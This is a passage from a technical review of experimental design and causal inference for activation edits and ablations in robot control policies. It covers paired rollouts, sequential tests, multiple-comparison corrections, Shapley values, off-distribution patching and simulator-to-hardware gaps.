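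Pairs become more like the last row as their trajectories diverge. Once the edit has moved the gripper by a centimetre, the same random seed adds its noise to a different situation, and a grasp that would barely have succeeded may barely fail, or the reverse. The two rollouts still share the difficulty of the scene, which can have a large effect on the outcome. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies five times each from five starting arrangements. Neither policy ever failed from three of the arrangements, and both mostly failed from a fourth. Testing one policy mainly on the easy arrangements and the other on the hard ones would have produced a large and entirely spurious difference.

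However, repeating a rollout doesn't always add evidence. If a policy always chooses the highest-scoring action and the simulator has no noise, fifty rollouts from the same start will be identical and count as one.

On hardware, changes in the laboratory can affect the results even when the scenes are matched. After reorganizing their laboratory, Kress-Gazit and colleagues reran a shirt-folding policy from four of the old scene arrangements. It failed all eight trials, though it had succeeded in 13 of 20 before. They recommend alternating between policies within a session, without telling the evaluator which one is running. This is unusually easy with activation edits, because the weights stay the same and software can switch the edit on or off at random before each trial.

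### Stopping early

With an ordinary significance test, running 20 trials, testing, and adding more if the result is unclear raises the chance of a false positive. Testing at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points raises it to about 14%. Experimenters may add trials this way because they don't know in advance how large the effect is.

A sequential test lets experimenters check the results repeatedly while limiting the overall false-positive rate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) develops one called STEP for success-or-failure outcomes. The experimenter sets a maximum number of trials and a total false-positive rate, and STEP divides that rate evenly among the trials. With a maximum of 500 trials and a rate of 5%, each trial adds 0.01 of a percentage point. For each possible number of trials, STEP then uses optimization to find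 the largest set of results at which the experimenter may stop without exceeding the false-positive rate allotted so far. In one comparison, two towel-folding policies had success rates of 56% and 92% over 50 trials each, and STEP would have stopped after 19 trials per policy.

Small differences still take many trials to detect. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues also compared the policy Octo in two settings (59 and 68 successes in 100) and Octo with OpenVLA (68 and 76). None of the tests they tried reached a decision. They estimate that about 500 trials per arm would be necessary if those were the true rates, which is close to the 445 and 491 given by the formula above.

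Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to any score between 0 and 1. Their method works like a series of bets. Applied to an edit, it starts with a capital of $X_0 = 1$ and updates it after each pair of rollouts,

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big[1 + \xi_n\,(r_n - r'_n)\big],$$

where $r_n$ is the unedited policy's score, $r'_n$ the edited policy's, and $\xi_n$ a stake between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier pairs. If the edit does no harm on average, the capital has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So the experimenter can stop as soon as it does and conclude, at the 5% level, that the edit does harm. With a constant stake of 0.5, an edit that turned every success into a failure would take eight pairs, since $1.5^8 = 25.6$.

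In a survey of many units, destructive edits therefore need very few rollouts, and weak edits take up most of them. An experiment that stops when the evidence looks strong tends to stop when chance has made the drop in success look larger than it is. The simplest way to measure the true drop is to run fresh rollouts.

### Testing many units

If none of 128 units matters and the experimenter tests each at the 5% level, about six will still appear to matter. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.04% here. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it raises the number of rollouts needed per unit from 430 to about 1,060, or 136,000 in total.

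The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the selected units, say to $q = 10\%$. The experimenter sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $qk/m$, and selects the units with the $k$ smallest p-values. This suits a search for candidates, but a claim about one particular unit needs the stricter standard.

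Whether a correction for multiple comparisons is needed depends on the claim. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues tested whether one policy beats another on all three tasks, using a significance level of 1% for each task and reporting 3% for the combined claim. That is more cautious than necessary. If the claim is false on some task, the experimenter can wrongly accept the combined claim only by getting a false positive on that task, which has a probability of at most 1%. Corrections are needed for claims that at least one of many units matters.

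Screening units first and confirming the results later takes fewer rollouts. Suppose each of the 128 units gets 50 rollouts, 6,400 in all, and those with five or more failures go on to a second round. About 13 harmless units will advance. A unit whose ablation lowers success from 95% to 90% has only a 57% chance of advancing, so the screen will miss nearly half of such units. The second round should be judged only on new rollouts, because the harmless units that reach it do so by failing unusually often by chance in the first.

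### Ablating random groups

Single ablations are wasteful because each rollout carries information about one unit only. If every rollout ablates a random group instead, it carries information about all of them. Afterwards, the experimenter compares, for each unit, the rollouts that ablated it with those that left it intact. Random choice ensures that the other ablations balance out on average. (Rush and colleagues' search for the quadruped's recovery neurons used growing groups of this kind.)

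If each rollout ablates eight of the 128 units, each unit is ablated in one rollout in sixteen. When the other seven ablations usually do no harm, about 4,700 rollouts give 80% power to detect a 5-point fall in success for every unit, compared with the 41,000 needed for single ablations. But if ablating eight units already reduces success to about half, outcomes are noisier and the number rises to about 13,000. Larger groups ablate each unit more often, but as they grow, the policy soon fails regardless of which other units are ablated.

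The design also measures a slightly different effect, that of ablating a unit when seven random others are missing too. This can be an advantage when two units, A and B, back each other up, so that ablating A alone changes nothing. In groups of eight, B is also missing in 7 of every 127 rollouts that lack A, so ablating A now appears to lower success by 5.5 points.

### Backup units and the Shapley value

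The Shapley value, from game theory, takes this idea further by averaging over groups of every size. Before applying it to lesion experiments, Eytan Ruppin's research group tried other ways to predict performance from combinations of lesions, first in *Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin) and then in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*. The second paper studied neural controllers of simulated agents that had evolved by artificial selection, and predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single lesions could. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) then introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis.

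Let $v(S)$ be the performance when the units in $S$ are intact and all others ablated. Start with everything ablated, restore the units one by one in some order, and record how much performance rises when unit $i$ comes back. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over all $n!$ possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big],$$

where $S_i(R)$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in the order $R$. The values of all units add up to the difference between the intact policy and the fully ablated one.

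For the two backup units, performance is 0 with both missing and 1 otherwise.

| Order of restoring | Rise due to A | Rise due to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of ablating it alone | 0 | 0 |

Single ablations assign both units zero, although the policy fails without them.

However, Shapley values alone can't identify a backup. If the job required both units together, the unit added last would get all the credit in each order, and the averages would again be 0.5 and 0.5. Single ablations do distinguish the cases, since ablating either unit would now reduce performance by the full 1. The interaction described in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) also distinguishes them. It is the contribution of the pair together minus the contribution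 of each unit when the other is missing. For the backups this is $1-1-1=-1$, and for the units that need each other it is $1-0-0=+1$.

Single ablations can also mislead in stranger ways. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, where, as with a robot, each action affects the network's next input. Silencing neuron 0 hardly changed the score. Yet removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than removing any other connection, and the Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 first.

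The neuron is the output for "no action". Another neuron excites it, and its connection to itself suppresses it. Without that self-connection, the network keeps selecting "no action" and the player stands still. Removing the whole neuron prevents this, and so does cutting both the self-connection and the exciting input. In the latter case, the second lesion repaired the damage done by the first, which testing one lesion at a time could not have revealed.

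Exact Shapley values require testing all $2^n$ combinations of units, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders instead. For 128 units, 1,000 orders would take about 127,000 rollouts, more than twice as many as the single ablations. Each unit's value would still have a standard error of up to 2 points of success. Since 128 units sharing 95 points average only 0.7 each, only a few dominant units would stand out. For the 18 layers of π0.5's action expert, the same number of orders takes about 17,000 rollouts, and the average share is above 5 points. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) presented variants that need less computation and tested them on simulated foraging agents with up to 100 neural elements.

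Another way to save rollouts is to measure some combinations and predict the rest. Kaufman and colleagues had results for 31 combinations of lesions in a nematode worm's eight pairs of sensory neurons, and trained a regression model to predict the other 225. On combinations left out of training, the model explained 65% to 80% of the variance, depending on the chemical the worm was following. A model like this may well miss a backup relationship between two units if no measured combination removes both.

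More rollouts won't solve another problem with Shapley values. When a unit's contribution is measured, half of the network is missing on average over the random orders. Many activations are then off-distribution, so a unit's Shapley value can reflect its usefulness in a badly damaged network more than its role in the intact one. Removing random groups of only a few units keeps the network closer to normal operation.

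### Outcomes other than success

A single Shapley value also does not show when a unit contributes, as *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* points out. Recording only whether a rollout succeeds has the same problem. Scoring reaching, grasping and placing separately would show at which stage an ablation does harm, without additional rollouts.

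Kress-Gazit and colleagues give an example with two policies that put an energy bar on a tray. They succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 trials, which is no evidence of a difference. But the first failed to grasp the bar or dropped it early in six trials, while the second picked it up every time and then took it to the wrong place. Fisher's exact test on six grasping failures against none gives a p-value of 0.02. (It would be fair to use that value only if someone had named grasping as an outcome beforehand. Otherwise it should prompt a new experiment.)

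Continuous measures can require even fewer rollouts. If an edit shifts the average of a measure by one standard deviation, about 16 rollouts per arm are enough to detect it with 80% power. A shift of half a standard deviation takes about 63. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues found that scores for partial progress distinguished policies in fewer rollouts than success did. Their method needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests of success.

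Time to completion is the most obvious such measure. In a bowl-pushing task, Kress-Gazit and colleagues saw one successful rollout finish in 4 seconds and another in 15, after the arm had moved back and forth above the bowl. But averaging over successes alone can mislead when the edit affects which rollouts succeed. Suppose the unedited policy takes 10 seconds in easy scenes and 20 in equally common hard ones, and the edit makes it fail in every hard scene. The average time of successful rollouts drops from 15 seconds to 10, and the edit seems to have made the robot faster. Recording the full time limit for each failure avoids this.

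Path deviation, the distance between the edited and unedited paths, is never negative, so an average above zero does not show that the edit had an effect. Two unedited rollouts from the same scene will also diverge if their noise differs. The experimenter should measure the distance between unedited rollouts too and test whether the edit adds to it.

Contact force can reveal an edit that makes a robot press too hard without failing. A few violent collisions may dominate the average, so it's safer to compare medians or ranks, or to count how often the force exceeds a limit set in advance. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also suggest measuring how close each rollout came to breaking a rule. One of their rules required the hand to stay above a certain height whenever it was touching something, and they scored each rollout by its smallest margin above that height.

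For walking robots, the time of the first fall contains more information than the number of falls. Some robots will still be upright when the rollout ends, so the experimenter knows only that any fall would have come later. Dropping these robots would bias the result towards early falls. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who outlive a trial, keeps the robots that are still upright in the count until observation stops. It estimates the share of robots still standing at each time, and the log-rank test compares the resulting curves as a whole. If one ablation makes half of the robots fall in the first second and another makes half fall gradually over a minute, the two have the same success rate after that minute but different survival curves.

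## Which causal claims does the evidence support?

With enough rollouts, an experimenter can be nearly certain that an edit changes what a robot does. Most people who edit a policy want to claim more, such as that some neurons keep the robot upright or that a layer stores the target's position. The table orders these claims roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Test that supports it | Rival explanation that remains |
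|---|---|---|
| This edit changes behaviour here | Run edited and unedited rollouts from the same starting states | Any disturbance of that size would do the same |
| The policy needs this component under these conditions | Replace its signal with several uninformative values and see the behaviour fail each time | The replacements themselves break the policy |
| The component's content is enough to produce the behaviour | Insert activations from a donor run and see the donor's behaviour appear | The insertion works through a route that the policy doesn't normally use |
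| The component carries this variable in ordinary operation | Swap the variable alone, predicting in advance what will change and what won't | Another variable always changed along with it |
| The same holds for other tasks, training seeds or robots | Repeat the tests on each | The tested cases share something that others lack |

The order is only rough, because the second and third claims don't imply each other. In an example by Heimersheim and Nanda, a behaviour requires both A and B, so restoring only one of them in a corrupted run doesn't bring the behaviour back. The unit values that Li and colleagues chose were enough to make the robot Cassie do a backflip, but that doesn't show that a backflip needs those units.

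Rush and colleagues' seven memory neurons are evidence for the second claim. The quadruped needed them as a group to recover from one kind of push, but nobody knows what they represent.

### What an intervention licenses

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper about language models, sorts claims by computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify claims on a higher one.

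The running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this shows only an association. If changing the layer makes refusals more frequent, the edit affects refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways may produce refusals just as well, or that the edit will work on new kinds of prompts. The counterfactual question is whether, in one past case, the model would have refused the same prompt if the layer had been different.

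Information that can be decoded from a robot policy may not affect what the policy does. Grant and colleagues could decode the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy from the late layers of every VLA they tested. Yet π0.5 completed a task in 29 of 30 trials when told *not* to do it.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, because somebody has to specify what stays fixed. That is easier to do for robots in a simulator. A researcher can run the policy twice from the same saved state with the same random draws, once with the edit and once without it, to see whether a particular grasp would have succeeded without the edit. The result applies only to that episode.

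A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how the study mapped verbs such as "encodes" onto the ladder, and the study acknowledges that researchers may use such verbs out of habit.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the chosen components include every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate parallel circuits that are normally inactive, and the metric captures the property of interest. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They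 picked the ten deliberately, so the count doesn't estimate how common the omission is.

### Activations that the policy never produces

Patching can activate circuits that are normally inactive when it creates activations the policy doesn't normally produce. Suppose two neurons in a walking controller trace a circle of radius 1 around the point (3, 3) once per stride, and an experimenter replaces the first neuron's value when the pair is at (4, 3). Any new value other than 2 moves the pair off the circle.

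- Zero gives (0, 3), which is two units outside the circle.
- The mean gives (3, 3), the centre of the circle, one unit from any state the controller normally reaches.
- A value resampled from another moment of the stride lies between 2 and 4, so the pair ends up at most one unit off and sometimes exactly on the circle.

Resampling is the mildest of the three interventions, but it still combines the values of two neurons from different moments. Satchel Grant (not Bryce Grant, who led the VLA experiments), Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that replacing single coordinates will eventually produce unnatural states unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the axes. Copying a whole layer's activations from one moment avoids this problem within that layer, though the layer may then conflict with the rest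 of the network.

An unnatural state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. The dangerous case is a patch that gives the expected result for the wrong reason, and Grant, Han and colleagues constructed a small network in which this happens. It receives four numbers, adds up the outputs of three units, and assigns the input to class A if the sum is positive. The third unit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

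which is zero for every natural input of either class. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the average A input and the average B input, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Both natural B inputs then count as A, so the patch seems to have found what distinguishes the classes.

But one of those inputs, (0, 0, 1, 0), has become (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units output zero and the third outputs $0.5+0.5-1+0.5 = 0.5$, so the entire score comes from a unit that the network never uses to recognize A.

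Replacing a real input with its class average can be just as misleading. The two natural A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), gives a score of zero. Replacing either input with this average would destroy the property that both share.

In an extended version of the network, the same patch has no unexpected effect in one context but makes the network output a third class in another. A policy passes through many contexts during a rollout, so a patch that has no unexpected effect at the first step may have one at the hundredth.

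The usual remedy is to compare replacement values. If the robot falls when the neuron is set to zero but walks normally when it is set to its mean or to resampled values, the zero caused the fall. If the robot falls with all three, the second claim in the table is much more credible, though all three could be unnatural in the same harmful way. Logging which units become active only under the edit would have revealed the false success in the small network.

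Grant, Han and colleagues also trained patches with a penalty for moving activations away from natural states. In a language model, this made the patched activations more natural without making the patches less accurate. The researchers caution that keeping activations closer to natural states lowers the risk of activating a dormant circuit but doesn't remove it.

A second control is an edit of equal size in a random direction. If random edits do as much harm, the chosen direction isn't special. However, random directions are a weak control, because many directions in a wide layer have little effect on later layers. A fair comparison should therefore include directions in which the activations normally vary, such as the principal component that nearly matched the selected feature in Jin and colleagues' test.

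### Sudden silencing in rats and songbirds

Neuroscientists have found that even a clean ablation can mislead. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments on rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When the researchers silenced a small part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats could no longer perform the task properly. Yet rats with a much larger permanent lesion there performed normally when tested 5 to 10 days later, with no practice in between. One rat underwent both procedures and showed the same contrast.

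Silencing a brain area called Nif in zebra finches ruined their song within minutes, but birds whose Nif had been destroyed sang normally two days later. Nif excites a second area, HVC, which is thought to time the song. Without that input, HVC malfunctioned at first but recovered over the next few days, probably because its neurons adjusted their own excitability. Silencing Nif therefore ruined the song more because HVC lost its usual level of input than because it lost information from Nif.

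Ablating a component of a robot policy resembles giving the drug, except that the policy's weights are fixed, so it can't recover. If the robot falls, the reason may only be that later layers are missing their usual level of input. Replacing the signal with its mean restores that level, which is another reason to prefer the mean to zero. An experimenter could also keep the component ablated and briefly retrain only the offsets and scales of the later layers. If the behaviour returned, the lost information was probably unnecessary.

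Results after retraining are ambiguous, as they were with MolmoBot's restricted connections, because the network may have learned to get the information elsewhere. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes the same ambiguity in biology, where an animal's recovery from a lesion can mean either that the area was never directly involved or that another area compensated.

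### Takeover inside the network

Other parts of a network can also compensate within the same prediction. Language models contain backup heads, attention components that normally contribute little to a task but contribute more when the main component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that the backup replaces about 70% of the lost contribution.

In a robot, this is easy to confuse with correction through the body. Suppose a steady wind moves the robot in the scalar loop by −0.1 at every step, and one component of the policy supplies the +0.1 that keeps it on its line. The experimenter ablates that component in three versions of the policy:

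| Measurement | No backup | Backup replaces 70% | No backup, but a running total in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in action with the rest of the network frozen | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Change in action on a recorded step | −0.1 | −0.03 | −0.1 |
| Final distance from the line in a rollout | −0.2 | −0.06 | 0 |

In the first row, the experimenter keeps all other components at their unedited values, so ablating a component removes only its direct contribution. In the second row, the rest of the network may respond, but the observation and memory come from a recording, so any difference between these two rows must arise inside the network. In the third row, the body and memory may respond too.

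An intervention that has no effect in a rollout is then easier to interpret. If it changes the action on the recorded steps, the feedback loop corrected the change. If it changes the action only when the rest of the network is frozen, another component compensated. If the action changes in neither case, the component had no direct effect on it in those states.

The frozen test misses components that act only through later layers, since freezing those layers blocks their influence. To test such a component, the experimenter has to ablate it together with its suspected backups. Flow-matching policies compute each prediction over several passes. If an edit applies only to the first of π0's ten passes, the other nine can partly undo it, so the recorded-step test should cover the complete prediction.

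### Total failures and null results

We may learn little about what a component does from an edit to it, even if the effect is large and repeatable. Jonas and Kording (2017) made this point in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated the processor, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others kept all three games from starting.

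Lesioning some transistors stopped only one game. These transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as adders, that one game happened to use in a way the others didn't. The lesions therefore don't identify a "Donkey Kong transistor", although such a selective effect would normally count as evidence of a specific function. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game.

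When Grant and colleagues set any one of the 24 layers in X-VLA, a VLA, to zero, its success rate fell to 0%. Because every layer gave the same result, the test can't distinguish a layer that finds the object from one that controls the gripper. SmolVLA often still worked after the same edit to its action expert, with an average success rate of 71.0% on one group of tasks, compared with 74.8% unedited.

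Donor activations can also cause uninformative failures. When Grant and colleagues inserted activations from one task into another, success on the second task fell to zero in both X-VLA and GR00T N1.5. They then measured how often the edited action was closer to the donor's action than to the normal one, leaving out near-ties. In X-VLA this happened in 99.8% of cases, so the donor's behaviour had replaced the original. In GR00T N1.5 it happened in 57.0%, compared with the roughly 50% that an action unrelated to either task would presumably score. Measured by the hand's velocity, GR00T's score was only 6.7%.

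The evidence for a causal claim is stronger when the claim predicts a particular change, such as a new destination or a different gait, that few other edits would produce. It also helps to show that a second edit has the opposite pattern of effects, sparing the behaviours that the first one harms. However, a selective effect only shows which behaviours depend on a part, not what the part computes.

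Null results also depend on the choice of task. Grant and colleagues deleted the instruction, which edits the input rather than an activation. On tasks where the goal is mostly clear from the scene, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 100% to 96%. On tasks where one scene allows several goals, it fell from 98% to 12%. The first set of tasks alone would wrongly suggest that the policy ignores language.

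The same doubt applies to single features. Grant and colleagues found that removing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. They attribute this to concepts being spread redundantly over several features, but some of those tasks may not have required the feature. To check, an experimenter needs at least one task or disturbance known to require the information. Even then, the component may still matter in untested situations.

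### From inserted content to a named variable

The strongest rollout evidence that inserted content is enough comes from a real UR10e arm. Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 the instruction for one of two tasks while overwriting layers 16 and 17 of its action expert with activations recorded during the other.

| Edit | Stacks blocks when told to put the plush toy in the bowl | Puts the toy in the bowl when told to stack blocks |
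|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, equal size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The random edits show that a disturbance of this size is not enough by itself to switch the task. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials with the edit, but went to the object without it. They conclude that the action expert holds a motor program tied to absolute positions.

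A simpler explanation is that the arm may just be repeating its recorded commands. The action expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so layer 17 is the last. If the intervention overwrites the activations at the end of that layer, only the final conversion into commands is left, and the current camera image can no longer influence the result. Playing the recorded commands back without a network would then produce the same movement, and would be an easy and useful control. A better test would be to insert the activations at an earlier layer, so that the remaining layers could adjust the movement to the displaced object.

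Another of their experiments comes closer to this. They left the instruction empty and edited the vision-language part of each model at the instruction's positions. The edits restored the choice of goal in four of five models, while random edits of equal size and edits taken from the wrong task did not. The policy still had the image and could compute the movement itself, so the edit presumably supplied only the goal.

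To claim that a component carries a named variable, the experimenter needs a simple model of the task that includes that variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formalizes this kind of claim with interchange interventions, which set part of a system to the value it would have under a different input. An alignment assigns each variable of the simple model to a part of the network. If the alignment is right, swapping a variable in the simple model should have the same result as swapping the corresponding activations in the network.

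For a variable such as the target's location, the simple model predicts that patching in activations from a run with the target on the left will send the hand left, and that patching in activations from a run with a different target in the same place will change nothing. Patching MolmoBot's middle connections produced both results. But the researchers patched only the first step of each episode, when the arm is presumably in its usual starting posture, so the target's position on the table and its direction from the hand change together. Either could be the variable. A donor run that starts with the arm elsewhere would distinguish them.

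### Other tasks, networks and robots

A result may not hold even for another version of the same model. One version of SmolVLA, trained for LIBERO's tabletop tasks, failed in all 500 episodes on a set of object tasks when Grant and colleagues removed the instruction. A version trained for a second benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded in 82% of its easy tasks without the instruction and 85% with it.

Claims about individual neurons identified by their index can't transfer to retrained networks, because two neurons in a layer can be swapped, along with all their connections, without changing what the network computes. A claim that might transfer is that each retrained controller contains a small group of memory neurons it needs to recover from a sideways push. Testing this requires repeating the whole search in every network. If all five networks tested contain such a group, one can be 95% confident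 that at least 55% of networks trained the same way would.

Simulators raise a further doubt, because their contacts and delays may differ from the robot's. Suppose an edit raises the correction in the scalar loop from $k = 0.5$ to 1.2. In a simulator without delay, each step multiplies an error by $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$, so the edited policy recovers faster than the original. Now suppose that the real robot acts on readings that are one step old:

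$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1}.$$

The unedited policy is still stable, but with $k = 1.2$ the error swings back and forth and grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.2} \approx 1.10$ per step, or about 95 times in 50 steps. The edit looks like an improvement in the simulator but makes the robot fall.

Differences between simulated and real contact can also reverse a result. If an edit leaves a gripper 0.2 off its target, the task can still succeed in simulation, where the handle tolerates an error of 0.25, but fail on a real handle that tolerates only 0.15.

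An experimenter can vary delay, friction and tolerances in the simulator and keep only the conclusions that hold under every variation. This won't catch effects that the simulator leaves out, so the most important edits also need trials on hardware. There is still little evidence of that kind. Grant and colleagues tested six models in simulation, but on the real arm they tested this kind of edit with only one model and one pair of tasks.

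### When is a working edit enough?

Some people who edit a policy don't need a causal account of it. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks, and that metrics such as reconstruction accuracy are poor evidence of useful understanding.

Two robotics results support this side. Buurmeijer and colleagues' edit made a real arm reliably choose the safe object. An operator who wants that behavior from the same arm with the same objects has direct evidence that the edit works, and gains little from knowing whether the probe found the policy's own representation of safety. Malili's single-step measure was also a useful predictor of success, even without proof of cause.

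Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that fit the test result but would fail in real use. For example, an edit that makes a robot avoid forks might depend on detecting shiny metal, in which case it would not make the robot avoid a ceramic knife. They accept that practical success may be enough for exploration, and that nobody has yet shown, in tests planned in advance, that their own approach predicts which edits will fail.

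The disagreement is smaller for robots than it might seem, because rollouts can test an edit directly in the conditions where people will use the robot. That is enough if those conditions are narrow and stable, as for an arm that repeats one task in a factory cell. But a household robot will meet objects that nobody tested, so knowing which variable the edit changes helps the experimenter choose what to test next, such as the ceramic knife.
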